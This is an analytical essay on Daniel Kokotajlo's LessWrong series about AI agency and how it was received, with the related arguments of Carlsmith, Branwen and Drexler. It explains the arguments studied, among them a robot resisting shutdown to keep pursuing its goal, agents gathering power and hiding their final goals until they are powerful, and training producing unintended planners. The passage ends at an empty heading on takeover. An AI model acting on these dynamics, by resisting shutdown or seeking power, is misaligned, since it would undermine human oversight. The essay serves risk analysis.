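# Daniel Kokotajlo's essays on agency (2021–2022): what they claim, how they were received, and how they relate to his forecasts

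## The question the essays set out to answer

*Agency: What it is and why it matters* is a series of six posts about artificial intelligence by Daniel Kokotajlo. They appeared between October 2021 and June 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of the debate about the risks of advanced AI. Kokotajlo had left a philosophy doctorate to study the future of AI. At the time, he worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He later worked at OpenAI and now directs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts. Ramana Kumar, an AI safety researcher, co-wrote one post, and Kokotajlo credits him with contributing most to the thinking behind the series.

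The posts respond to a complaint about the standard argument for AI risk. According to that argument, an AI system with a goal has reason to gather money and influence and to stop people from switching it off, because doing so helps with almost any goal. If the system is also more capable than the people around it, they may lose control of it. Critics asked why anyone should expect AI systems to have goals of this kind, since translation software is useful without them. Kokotajlo agreed that this was a gap in the argument and described his series as a pontoon bridge across it.

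### Agents, tools and goals

Loosely, an agent is something that pursues objectives using a model of how the world works. Joseph Carlsmith's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), gives the example of a person who wants to travel to New York. She buys a flight, double-checks when it leaves and gets up early to pack. She takes each step because she expects it to help her get there.

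A tool AI does a bounded task for a person and leaves the person to act. Holden Karnofsky, who brought the term into the debate in the early 2010s, used Google Maps as his example. The software scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. Karnofsky said that a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data, but a tool is then instructed to summarise the calculation for its user, while an agent is instructed to carry out the action. He thought programmers could nearly always separate the two steps, and so keep the intelligence without the agency.

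The series builds on the idea of a planner. In *P₂B*, the earliest post, Kokotajlo and Kumar define planning as using a world model to predict the consequences of possible actions, and then taking the actions with good predicted consequences. For example, a commuter whose train line has closed uses her world model, which is what she knows about the streets and the timetable, to work out how long the bus and the walk would take, and then sets off on the quicker one. Google Maps doesn't meet this definition because it works out routes but doesn't act on them. A commuter who takes a route out of habit does count as a planner if she reliably takes the one that careful thought would pick, though perhaps a brittle one, since her habits may fail her in an unfamiliar city.

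A final goal is something a planner wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues to achieve a final goal. LessWrong's reference article *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of plane tickets, which people buy to get somewhere, without needing to value the purchase itself. Some instrumental goals, called convergent instrumental goals, help with nearly every final goal. For example, a woman who wants to open a bakery and a man who wants to climb Everest will both do better with money, good health and accurate information. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that acquiring resources is a convergent instrumental goal for machines too, since a system can achieve almost any goal better with more matter, energy and time.

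The claim covers most goals, not all, and a system whose goal takes only limited effort might gather only what it needs. The claim is also about possible agents, and it is not a forecast of what engineers will want to build or succeed in building. Someone can therefore fully accept the claim about convergent instrumental goals and still expect future AI systems to be mostly tools such as route planners and translators. Kokotajlo had in mind this gap between a claim about possible agents and a forecast of what will be built.

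### The dispute as it stood in 2021

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, had argued since 2016 that such a future would not last. In a comment under the first post, Kokotajlo named Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* as his biggest influence. Branwen makes two arguments, one about economics and one about intelligence.

The economic argument is that people in the loop are slow. If a human overseer accounts for a share *h* of the time each decision takes, faster software can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/*h*, a limit engineers call Amdahl's law. For example, if the overseer of a trading algorithm causes half the delay, the firm can at most double its speed while it keeps her, but a rival that removes its overseer can exceed that limit. The better the software gets, the more a firm gains by taking the person out. Branwen adds that people become worse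 at checking as they come to rely on the machine. His best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human errors, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and the players' role had shrunk to preparing openings.

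Chess is a favourable case for Branwen because every game ends in a clear result, so everyone can soon see whether the human is helping. Hospitals and ministries have no such clear test of whether their human overseers help. Branwen grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, or even stop it in places. But he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there, because customers want to arrive at their destination and good advice about the route is only a substitute.

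His argument from intelligence is more unusual. Learning and reasoning involve choices, such as which data to study, how long to compute and which experiment to run next. A system that makes these choices well will learn more with fewer resources. In clinical trials, for example, researchers who examine results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed design would need. Branwen also gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent can never do worse than the best tool, because an agent can always refrain from acting and so behave exactly like a tool. He says this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when action is useless, and a horizon long enough for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses.

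The proof compares only performance and leaves out the harm an agent might do, which was the reason for preferring tools. Branwen also stretches the word "action". He counts a neural network's choice of which part of an image to examine closely as a form of agency, but a network can be very good at that without seeking money or power. So the argument from intelligence gives fair support to the claim that capable systems will make decisions about their own computation. The further claim that they will pursue goals out in the world depends more on the economic argument.

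K. Eric Drexler, by contrast, objected in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that studies of superintelligence had modelled AI on an idealised human decision-maker. In the abstract, he proposes starting instead with how people produce AI systems, which is through research and development, and with what the systems do, which is provide services by performing tasks. He called this model Comprehensive AI Services. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes his view that "agents are a class of service-providing products" and not a necessary engine of progress.

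Kokotajlo pointed his readers to AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's summary of the report. In the model, as Shah (2019) describes it in *Reframing Superintelligence*, developers build a growing collection of specialised services for bounded tasks, such as translation or medical diagnosis. In time they automate AI research too, and the technology begins to improve itself before any single general agent exists. Drexler thus agreed with the people he was criticising that AI could surpass human abilities, perhaps very fast, but he disagreed that it would have to be an agent to do so.

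Carlsmith tried to put a number on the question. His report breaks the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The premises concern what he calls APS systems, which have three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
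- **Agentic planning:** they have objectives, use a model of the world to work out how to achieve them, and then act on the resulting plan.
- **Strategic awareness:** their models are good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system could work out about as well as a person what would happen if someone tried to turn it off.

AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans in this sense but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the game. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not count as an agentic planner, since it does not use the plan to choose its own actions. Carlsmith does not require the system to maximise a formal utility function, and a system that can only answer questions may still qualify.

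The second premise is that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems once they are feasible. Carlsmith gave it 80%, mainly because such systems would be useful. Running a company or a research programme, for example, seems to require someone who can foresee consequences and choose accordingly. He added that training a planner might be the cheapest way to automate many tasks, and that planning might emerge without anyone intending it. He counted all of these as incentives, in the broad sense that if the only affordable tables are made of flammable wood, people who want tables have an incentive to make flammable ones.

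The other 20% came mostly from Carlsmith's distrust of the intuition that some tasks obviously require planning and a broad understanding of the situation. He thought that claims of the form "humans use Y to do X, so AI will need Y to do X" had a poor record. For example, one might have expected a self-driving car to need a general understanding of its surroundings, but the cars of 2021 had little. Perhaps collections of specialised systems would handle most of the tasks that seem to require an agent.

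Such collections complicate the contrast with Drexler. Carlsmith imagines a company that replaces its chief executive with several programs. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the approved plan into tasks. No single program has the goal of running the company, but together they plan on its behalf with an understanding of its position. The whole collection can be an APS system under Carlsmith's definition. A world of services therefore counts against his premise only if the services do not together form an agent, and inspecting them individually will not show whether they do.

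Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities, including the 80% he gave to strong incentives to build agents, and arrived at roughly 5% for catastrophe by 2070. He raised that estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. With the other five factors of the original calculation held fixed, certainty about the incentives would have raised the result only to a little over 6%, while someone closer to Drexler who put the premise at 20% would have ended up near 1%. The question of whether agents would be needed therefore mattered most for readers who doubted that they were coming. Kokotajlo took Drexler's report to imply that the chance of agents proving unnecessary was much higher than 20%, and he himself thought even 20% was too high.

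### What Kokotajlo undertook to show

Kokotajlo states two conclusions in his introductory post of December 2021. One is that, when human-level AI agents become possible, they will be able to outcompete the human-tool hybrids of the time in every important competition. A human-tool hybrid is a group of people who make the decisions themselves and use AI tools to carry them out, such as an investment firm whose analysts consult a model before they trade. His examples of important competitions include those for money, power, knowledge and control of the long-term future.

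This claim goes well beyond Carlsmith's premise. Carlsmith's argument needed only strong incentives to build agents, and he expected other kinds of AI to play a large part in the economy regardless. Kokotajlo claimed that agents could outcompete the alternatives in every important field. He described futures where cheaper and better tools leave agents without a use as incoherent, or at least very implausible. His claim would be false if people with tools kept their lead over human-level agents in even one important field. But it has no date, and it concerns what agents will be able to do, so a law that kept them out of some market would not count against it.

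The other conclusion, which Kokotajlo calls "agency as byproduct", is more modest. It is only that some plausible training processes will produce agents even though their designers were not aiming for them. Carlsmith had described how developers who train a system very hard to predict text could end up with one that makes and executes plans internally, because planning helps with prediction. The developers might be unable to tell. Natural selection is a loose precedent, since it favoured only reproduction and still produced people who make plans.

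Kokotajlo said he had had the ideas for about a year without turning them into rigorous research, and suspected that, given his priorities, he never would. He planned to write them up over a couple of weekends so that they would not distract him from his main job, and said he would not be offended if people did not read the essays. He acknowledged that agents were probably a special case of some wider class of powerful optimising systems, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, seemed to think. He wrote only about agents because he did not yet understand the wider class well enough.

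Kokotajlo (2021), in *Agency*, the contents page of the series, later added that finishing it had become a lower priority because other people were writing good posts along similar lines. He named two of them, which LessWrong's *Agency*, an index of posts on the subject, dates to 26 March and 2 April 2022, so the note cannot be older than that April. All five instalments in his original outline did appear. With the introduction they make six posts, and the first to come out preceded the introduction by six weeks:

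- **24 October 2021, *P₂B: Plan to P₂B Better*** (with Ramana Kumar): reduces the convergent instrumental goals to a single one, more and better planning towards one's goal.
- **4 December 2021, *Agency: What it is and why it matters*:** introduces the series and announces its conclusions.
- **4 December 2021, *Agents as P₂B Chain Reactions*:** describes agents as planners whose successes feed further planning.
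- **December 2021, *Interlude: Agents as Automobiles*:** answers Carlsmith's doubts with a comparison to self-propelled vehicles.
- **23 May 2022, *Gradations of Agency*:** sorts systems into levels of agency.
- **6 June 2022, *Why agents are powerful*:** argues that agents will outcompete the alternatives.

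## What an agent is: planning, feedback loops and six levels

Kokotajlo based his definition of an agent on planning. He started with what almost any planner has reason to do, then asked what happens when the planner succeeds. By the last post, he had changed his mind about whether planning was essential to agency.

### Plan to plan better

*P₂B* opens with a maxim that Kokotajlo and Kumar think suits nearly every planner: "make there be more and/or better planning towards your goal." A planner can follow it in three ways:

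- It can make planners that share its goal better at planning, for instance by getting them new data or faster algorithms.
- It can give those planners better options, such as more money, more power or a better location.
- It can make there be more of them, by keeping itself running, hiring subordinates, winning converts or building successors.

The most readily available planner is usually the planner itself, so much of this consists of looking after and improving oneself. The acronym P₂B appears in its own expansion, "Plan to P₂B Better", because a better plan may include another step to improve planning.

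The essay's everyday example is a person who walks through a building while looking at Twitter. He can't yet plan how to grab the door handle because he doesn't know where it is, so he glances up. The glance helps him open the door only indirectly, by slightly improving his model of the world so that a moment later he can plan when and where to reach.

When a planner can't reach its goal with one obvious action, it hands the job to something better placed, typically its own future self. Kokotajlo and Kumar call this "passing the buck". To make "better placed" more exact, they suggest counting the changes needed to turn the current world into one where the planner has what it wants. A good instrumental step reduces that number, or lets later steps reduce it faster. They add that planning corrects itself, since a planner with a poor map can plan to get a better one.

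*Slack in Cells, Slack in Brains*, a March 2026 essay on leaving room in one's schedule, still uses P₂B. It describes the core of the idea as planning to make a better plan once more information arrives, because nobody knows enough to plan everything in advance. The door handle example illustrates this, but Kokotajlo and Kumar claim more, because they also want the maxim to cover survival, money and allies.

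To show that it does, they went through the convergent instrumental goals in two standard sources, Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Omohundro's example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot that wants only to win at chess. If someone turns it off, it will play no more games, so it has reason to resist. In P₂B's terms, it is maintaining the number of planners with its goal by preserving itself. If it learns faster, it becomes a better planner and will play better in every later game. More space, energy and matter let it take more effective actions.

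To explain why an agent would preserve its goals, Omohundro imagines one that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. By the original agent's standards, the world has lost a planner that served its goal and gained an equally capable one that works against it.

Bostrom argues that self-copying software has little reason to care about any particular copy, so keeping its goal can matter more to it than its own survival. This fits the grouping and also follows from the maxim, since a planner tries to increase the number of planners with its goal, whichever machine they run on.

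But Bostrom also describes agents that would change their own final goals. An agent that nobody trusts to keep its side of a bargain might make honouring its commitments a final goal, and let others inspect the change, to get better deals. It would then have better options, but no planner with exactly the original goal would be left. So the branches of P₂B can conflict, and Kokotajlo and Kumar give no rule for weighing one against another. They do agree that the longer lists remain useful.

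### Objections to P₂B

The authors themselves raised the objection that their claim might be trivially true, because they had defined "planner" and "better" so broadly. They answered "Fair enough", but defended the claim as a useful foundation for answering questions about agency. A commenter complained that they hadn't said which questions. One of the authors replied that they wanted to explain what agency is and why it is powerful, competitive and favoured by selection. This is a reasonable defence, but it means that the maxim's value depends on how useful it is in the later posts.

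Another commenter thought it a stretch to say that gathering resources serves planning. One could just as easily say that planning serves gathering resources, because a better planner can use resources it couldn't use before. The commenter conceded that this might be nitpicking and that something central stayed the same under either description, but the objection is a good one. The woman who wants to open a bakery can carry out better plans if she has savings, and better plans will bring her more savings, but this doesn't make either one the purpose of the other.

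One commenter raised a more technical objection about optimal policies. An optimal policy is a rule that gives the best action in every situation, and in principle someone could write it out as an enormous lookup table. A machine that ran on the table would do no thinking, so it could never learn to think better. Yet optimal policies tend to gather power and avoid destruction, the commenter noted, which made better planning seem a doubtful explanation of those goals. Another reader replied that, under the essay's definition, anything that acts like a planner is a planner. On that view, the machine improves its planning whenever it takes an action that will help with its apparent goal later.

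The reply is partly right. In the row for "near a door, eyes on phone", the table would list "look up", and the next action would depend on where the handle turned out to be. So the machine can benefit from new data and money, but not from a faster algorithm or more time to think, because it doesn't calculate anything. All its useful actions count as "better planning" only if the phrase means being better placed to reach the goal. That meaning brings back the previous objection, since being better placed depends largely on resources.

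A planner might also keep improving its planning forever and never act. Kokotajlo and Kumar answer that P₂B is only an instrumental goal, and that a planner should take any obvious action that leads directly to its final goal. They think endless postponement is mostly an issue in artificial decision problems.

Their rule is too simple, though. Take someone who wants to give as much as possible to charity and whose savings grow by 5% a year. She could give away her £1,000 today, which is an obvious and direct action. If she waited ten years, she would have about £1,630 to give, but she would then have the same reason to keep waiting. She stops waiting because she will die or because people need the money sooner, and neither reason is part of P₂B. In the comments, one of the authors strongly favoured postponement, saying that for almost any goal the best approach was to focus mostly on P₂B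 and only occasionally spend a little effort on how to achieve the goal itself.

Kokotajlo and Kumar do recognize that planners save effort by replacing calculation with habit, and that some come to want things that were once only a means, such as money or power, for their own sake. Kokotajlo and Kumar credit the AI researcher Richard Ngo with applying this idea to machines. In his argument, power and knowledge are useful in so many environments that training may well produce systems that want them for their own sake.

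A last objection was that the maxim assumes a planner has one well-defined goal. A commenter asked about a mind made up of two parts with different goals, both of which would gain from a trade. The trade seems rational, but it isn't clear whose goal it serves. One of the authors replied that a planner, by definition, has a goal or something that plays the role of one. That keeps the theory consistent, but it excludes people and organisations to the extent that they are divided.

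### The chain reaction

In December 2021, Kokotajlo defined an agent as a kind of feedback loop. The loop begins when a planner improves its own planning, which helps it make further improvements. The input is one or more systems that sense, learn and plan, together with some stock of data, knowledge, money and power. The output is more of these systems, or better ones, with a larger stock.

Kokotajlo compares the loop of sensing, learning and planning to fire. Fire takes in heat, fuel and oxygen and produces more heat, which ignites whatever fuel is nearby. Baking soda and vinegar also react vigorously, but the foam won't set off anything else in the kitchen. Fire matters much more because so many things can fuel it, and he thinks the loop is similarly general.

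Each resource doesn't have to grow on every turn of the loop. The baker may spend most of her savings on an oven, which leaves her with less money for a while but a better way of earning it. After a year she can see from her sales records which loaves to drop. Later she uses her profits to open another shop and hire a manager, who is another planner working at least partly towards her goal.

Suppose a rival plans just as carefully, but a new road takes away his customers and he goes bankrupt in his first winter. By Kokotajlo's definition he was only a planner, because his feedback loop never started. In the ordinary sense, though, he was an agent too. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, interpret agency as goal-directedness, or acting as if trying to direct the world in some particular direction. The rival did that until he closed. *Agency in Humans and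 AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, describes agency as a capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents, which he also had.

Kokotajlo admitted that he had not fully captured the intuitive concept of an agent. He thought these chain reactions were important and close enough to it that he would use the word for them until someone objected. At this stage he also presumed that a loop counted only if it resulted from some sort of planning.

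### Six levels

In May 2022 he considered what might sit at the centre of such a loop. He proposed a loose hierarchy of ways a creature can decide what to do, inspired by something the philosopher Daniel Dennett had written. This was probably Dennett's "Tower of Generate and Test", which Peter Godfrey-Smith describes in *Towers and Trees* (2025). Darwinian creatures, at the bottom, adapt only through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error. Popperian creatures can try out an action in their heads and discard it if it looks bad, and Gregorian creatures use social tools, especially language. Kokotajlo's version has a level for imitation below imagination, and two levels at the top for learning how to think.

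His simplest creature runs from red things and towards green ones. If it is a small animal looking for fruit, it might change as follows from level to level:

1. It does what worked for its ancestors. Animals that avoided red survived, so it avoids red. If the red fruit in its own valley is harmless, it goes hungry anyway.
2. It does what has worked for itself. It reacts at random to begin with and learns to avoid whichever colour made it ill. This takes a memory and some signal of reward, and it has to suffer for each lesson.
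3. It does what worked for similar animals in similar situations. It sees a neighbour peel a red fruit and eat it safely, so it peels one too.
4. It imagines several plans and takes the one that turns out best in its head. Some fruit hangs over a stream, and no neighbour has ever reached it. The animal pictures wading in, then pictures climbing out along a branch, and chooses the branch.
5. It learns from experience how to think. At level 4 it had a fixed way of deciding how many plans to consider and for how long. Now it discovers that comparing many routes pays off at a stream, and that it should run at once when a hawk appears.
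6. It improves its thinking by imitation or imagination. It might copy an older animal's practice of planning the way home before setting out, or foresee that its usual way of choosing routes would fail in a flood and change it beforehand.

Kokotajlo says that each step up takes more computation but, if done right, works in a wider range of situations. He leaves readers to work out why level 4 is more powerful than level 3. The example of the fruit over the stream suggests that level 3 is weaker because an imitator needs someone to imitate. A creature at a high level would still spend much of its time at lower ones, because planning takes a lot of computation. Kokotajlo's example is brushing one's teeth, which takes thought the first few times and then runs on autopilot. Deciding when to switch to autopilot is hard, but a creature at level 5 can learn to do it.

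In 2022, a reader asked where people and the AI systems of the day belonged among the levels. The reader's quick guess put most humans at levels 4 to 5, AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, at level 5, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 at level 4 with the right prompting. Kokotajlo would have put humans at level 6, though he agreed that most of their thinking happened at lower levels. He described learning from books to make decisions by calculating expected value, which was imitation, and then modifying the method after imagining how it would behave in strange cases. The reader had thought level 6 required both copying a way of thinking and improving one by imagining how it would work, while Kokotajlo had meant that either was enough. They agreed that it would be better to split the level, since many more people can do the first than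 the second.

AlphaZero fits the theory awkwardly because the levels describe how a system thinks, while the chain reaction is about what it gains by thinking. The program looks ahead and has learned which moves are worth considering, so it ranks fairly high on the levels. Better play in training also gave it better games to learn from, but its developers built that loop, and the program never chose a move in order to gain money, computing power or knowledge of anything beyond the board. A system can therefore reach level 4 or 5 without being an agent in Kokotajlo's sense.

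He still expected the two to go together. In June 2022 he wrote that if one keeps selecting for systems that learn fast and score highly in a large and diverse range of environments, they will climb the levels until they are agents. He thought someone could build a powerful system that wasn't an agent, but only by doing something clever and costly. He also conjectured, more formally but without proof, that for a sufficiently large *x*, the most powerful and general algorithm with complexity and computing requirements *x* is an agent.

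### The revised definition and its circularity

In the same post, Kokotajlo returns to whether a loop needs a planner and answers "sorta". An animal at level 3 can behave remarkably like a planner as long as it has successful neighbours to copy, but it will do worse where there are no good examples. He says he could have kept his original definition and counted only loops at level 4 and above as agents, but he prefers to say that the key thing is any self-sustaining process that feeds on instrumental resources and spreads to acquire more. A planner is one example of such a process, roughly as ordinary fire is one example of a chain reaction, along with vinegar on baking soda and neutrons in uranium. He now calls P₂B a stepping stone to this broader idea.

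The revision largely answers the objections about lookup tables and resources, because planning no longer has to explain everything. It also moves the theory further from how people ordinarily talk about agents. In the revised theory, a weed is a better example of the key thing than the bankrupt baker, who made careful plans but accumulated nothing. By turning soil and sunlight into more weed, it accumulates matter and energy, two of the resources on Omohundro's list, without using anything above level 1.

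On this definition, a process counts as an agent only while it is successfully gathering money, knowledge and power. The claim that agents gain power is therefore close to true by definition. It doesn't show how likely a new process is to gain power, because the processes that failed don't count as agents.

To learn something about her chances, we have to identify agents by a feature they have before they succeed. Goal-directedness, as MacDermott and colleagues use the term, would work. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring agency inside a language model with linear probes, which are simple statistical tests on the model's internal activity, and then turning it up or down. That could work only if agency is a property of the system itself, regardless of what the system has accumulated.

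When agents are identified this way, Kokotajlo's theory includes an empirical claim. He writes that the really big loops tend to have planners in the middle directing them, and that the biggest tend to have algorithms at level 6 or above. He accepts that this is false in some possible worlds. His revision makes the claim easier to test, since it no longer rules out a loop without a planner by definition.

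Suppose a hundred bakers plan for themselves and a hundred copy the most successful shop in town, all starting with the same savings. After ten years, we compare what each group owns, including the bakers who went out of business. If nothing in the town changes, the copiers might come out ahead, since copying takes little effort and everyone can see which recipe is best. The planners should gain when a new road opens or the price of flour doubles and there is nobody to copy. Kokotajlo is betting that the most important competitions involve changes like these, and that planning gains enough in them to outweigh the effort it takes.

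## Why agents should win: the arguments and their weak points

To show that agents will matter, Kokotajlo argued that people will find them worth building, that training can produce them even when nobody intends it, that they will beat people who use AI tools, and that slightly superhuman agents could take over the world.

### Agents will be worth building

The case for building agents grew out of a disagreement between Kokotajlo and Carlsmith over how strong the incentives to build APS systems would be. In his review of Carlsmith's report, Kokotajlo put the chance of strong incentives at 90%, against Carlsmith's 80%. Other reviewers' estimates ranged from 20% to 90%. The difference between the two men hardly affects the estimated chance of catastrophe by 2070, raising Carlsmith's original 5% to a little under 6%. Kokotajlo's own estimate was 65%, mainly because he thought that AI systems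 would be harder to align and that people would rarely recover once these systems began seeking power on a large scale.

Kokotajlo cared about the ten points because he distrusted the reason for them, Carlsmith's suspicion of claims that a task obviously requires planning. In his post on automobiles, he applied this suspicion to the early days of steam, when engines were too heavy and weak to move themselves. A cautious observer might have taken this as a clue about which engines would matter economically, and expected conveyor belts and cranes to handle transport. Kokotajlo thought this observer should have been more than 90% sure that self-propelled vehicles would be useful if anyone could build them.

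He added examples of people correctly guessing what a task would require. Self-driving cars have to recognise images and find a path, programs that play board games benefit from searching through possible moves, and warehouse owners turned to robots that drive around. He suspected that the historical record makes such guesses look less reliable than they are, because engineers first automate the tasks that have easy shortcuts.

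A reader replied that this bias should be strongest for tasks such as Go and art, which attracted most of their interest after they began to look feasible. Chess was different, because people treated it as a central problem long before they could make progress on it. If chess had a much quicker shortcut than people expected, their intuitions really were poor.

The same reader thought Kokotajlo was underrating hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once we know it. Kokotajlo had also imagined a sceptic in 1950 who refused to be more than 90% sure that powerful, portable computers would be useful to armies. The reader pointed out that an army could have kept its computers in one place and sent out the results. Kokotajlo conceded that he shouldn't have used the word "portable".

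The reader also objected on statistical grounds that a forecaster who gives "yes" an 80% chance expects it to be right four times in five, despite his reasons for "no". One technology about which similar doubts proved wrong is therefore no evidence against him, though it would count against someone who had given "yes" only 1%.

Kokotajlo agreed, and said he meant the analogy only to show that high confidence can be reasonable despite doubts like Carlsmith's. He still had to give readers positive reasons for that confidence. The reader wasn't convinced even of this, arguing that nobody today can forget how useful cars are and judge the question as people did then. Kokotajlo replied that this part of his argument wouldn't persuade anyone who didn't share his intuition about the past.

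His main positive reason came from Branwen. Some of the jobs people want to automate consist of gathering data, building a general model of the world, planning how to achieve something and carrying out the plan. Anything that does all of this is an agent by definition. This is a better argument than the analogy, but it depends on what the customer wants. A bakery owner who wants higher profits may not care whether one system plans and acts or software drafts plans for her staff to carry out.

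Kokotajlo also argued that general agents could save on development costs. A purpose-built conveyor belt might beat a lorry on most individual routes, but a manufacturer can spread the cost of designing one lorry over thousands of routes. Similarly, a company that has paid to develop one general agent can copy it for almost any job, even if a specialised tool would do most of those jobs better.

In *Why agents are powerful*, Kokotajlo (2022) extended the comparison to how agents store their goals. A lorry carries its cargo in a compartment, and the rest of the machine is mostly unaffected by what is inside until it arrives. He expected a capable agent to store its final goal similarly while it gathered knowledge and power, and to act on the goal directly only at the end. In a comment on the earlier post, he had concluded from this that people often won't know an agent's goal until the agent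 is already powerful.

However, the comparison leaves out the people who steered cars for more than a century. General-purpose AI could likewise become very common while people kept making the decisions, so Kokotajlo needed a separate argument to show that AI would take over those decisions.

Carlsmith's 80% came up again years later, in the comments under *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, an essay by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Yudkowsky mocked the figure as an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. Another commenter pointed out that Carlsmith had written about strong incentives to build APS systems, a narrower class than agentic AI. Yudkowsky accepted the correction and offered to bet. The commenter still gave the claim only a 90%, or perhaps 95%, chance of being true, because some other design might be more competitive by the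 time anyone could build an APS system.

Another participant in that discussion argued that people deserve credit for a correct prediction made in advance, but none for saying afterwards that it was obvious. By this standard, Kokotajlo can earn only a little credit from this premise even if it proves true, because the 90% probability he gave it is only 1.125 times Carlsmith's 80%.

### Agency as byproduct

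Kokotajlo gives the same explanation for accidental agents as for useful ones: "Agency works; it's powerful and general." He claims that selecting for power and generality yields agents, and he treats this as a restatement of his conjecture that the best algorithm of any sufficiently large size is an agent.

The conjecture is about which algorithm is best, while the claim about selection is about which algorithm developers will find. Suppose a company trains software to manage a van that restocks vending machines, and scores it on each day's sales. The rule "refill whatever has sold out" scores well. Software that saved up for a second van would sell far more over a year, but saving wouldn't raise its score on the days it put money aside, so training wouldn't favour saving.

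Kokotajlo could answer that his conjecture concerns systems that do well in a wide range of environments. If the company instead scored whole years of trading in a hundred different cities, the best algorithm might well be one that saves and invests. Training might still fail to find it, because the usual methods start from random settings and make a long series of small changes that raise the score. A habit of saving, without the skill to buy a van at the right moment, could lower sales, so training might settle on an excellent rule for refilling instead. Kokotajlo also gives no estimate of how large an algorithm has to be before agents perform best.

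To anyone who thought of a better strategy than accumulating resources, Kokotajlo replied that a planner with enough knowledge and power would notice and adopt it, modifying itself if it had to. This supports the claim that agents are powerful once they exist, but it doesn't show that training will produce them, since a system must already be a capable planner before it can notice a better strategy.

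However, Kokotajlo's conclusion about byproducts needs a much weaker assumption than his conjecture. He set out to show only that some plausible training processes produce agents by accident. This requires a little planning to help a little, and more planning to help more. Software that plans one day ahead might stock up before a holiday and outsell software that doesn't. Planning a week ahead might help it avoid roadworks, and planning a year ahead might lead it to save for the second van. Each improvement in planning raises the software's score, even though the developers asked only for sales.

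Researchers call the result a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, possibly not the one its developers intended. The argument makes such systems plausible where the path to them is this smooth, but it doesn't show how common such paths are.

Kokotajlo presents all of this as an empirical claim, and thinks conveyor belts everywhere clearly would not have served people better than automobiles. We know this from long experience with automobiles, but in 2022 he had only the analogy and his theory to go on for AI agents.

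### Agents against people with tools

One objection is that AI tools will improve along with AI agents, so people who use the tools might always stay ahead. Kokotajlo answers that agents can use the tools too. If an investment firm and an AI agent both have the best forecasting software, the firm has an advantage only if its analysts add something that the agent can't. He thinks that AI will eventually do whatever a person on the team does, faster and better, and that the team will then keep up only if the person doesn't interfere.

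One reader asked why people couldn't become superhuman by connecting a tool AI to their brains. Kokotajlo agreed that tools can enhance people, but said AI agents would, by default, have the same tools. He compared upgraded humans to horses, which lost to automobiles despite selective breeding and horseshoes. He acknowledged that a government might let people use certain tools and forbid agents from using them, but said his claim was about what happens if developers simply carry on.

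His other comparison, which Branwen had also used, was with chess. Kokotajlo said chess programs had become so good that a person who overruled one was probably making a mistake.

This history fits his claim about the long run, but it fits poorly with the bolder claim he introduced the series with, that human-level agents will be able to beat the hybrids of their own time. IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but Branwen's dates for the decline of human-computer teams imply that people could still contribute to them for roughly a decade after that.

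Kokotajlo could reply that a 1997 chess program wasn't a general agent. It couldn't replace the human on the team, who compared the advice of several programs and decided which to trust. An agent that was human-level at everything could, and it would work faster and never get tired. But this reply works only if "human-level" means at least as good as people at every part of the job, and then much of the conclusion is already in the premise. A system that matched people on average but was worse at some things would leave room for hybrids wherever those things mattered.

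Another reader doubted that Kokotajlo really disagreed with Drexler. Kokotajlo had called Drexler's vision of AI services "a beautiful fantasy" because there would be agents as well. The reader thought Drexler wanted to avoid only agents whose goals cover large parts of our world, such as one that tries to make as many paperclips as possible. The reader contrasted this with an agent whose goals concern only some distant universe.

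Kokotajlo was surprised by this reading and didn't accept that the agent with the distant goal would leave our world alone. He thought it might take over anyway, or at least that the answer wasn't obvious without more details.

The exchange did not cover more ordinary agents, such as one that has to translate a contract by Friday. Such an agent plans and acts, but extra money or power would help it very little, and the deadline leaves it no time to gather them. *investigating the role of agency in ai x risk*, an essay on the EA Forum, separates the claim that power would help with a wide range of goals from the claim that superintelligent agents will pursue it, and argues that the strength of both claims depends on which goals such agents are likely to have. If most commercial tasks are like translating the contract, agents could replace people in many jobs without becoming the resource-gathering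 loops of Kokotajlo's theory.

Services and agents can also overlap. In Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of interacting services instead of one independent agent. A company can sell an agent's work as a service, so Drexler and Kokotajlo could both be right, Drexler about how people would first meet powerful AI and Kokotajlo about agents displacing people who use tools.

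Kokotajlo didn't think that displacement had to end badly, since an AI agent could take over its owner's decisions and still pursue her goals. But he saw a further danger, which he compared to aircraft. Once computers do the flying, a plane that carries a pilot loses to a drone that needs no cockpit. Similarly, an agent that looks after human interests might lose to one that doesn't. He hoped that people would never let competition become that fierce, and that agents on their side would prevent anyone from building agents that didn't look after human interests.

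### Could a small advantage be enough to take over?

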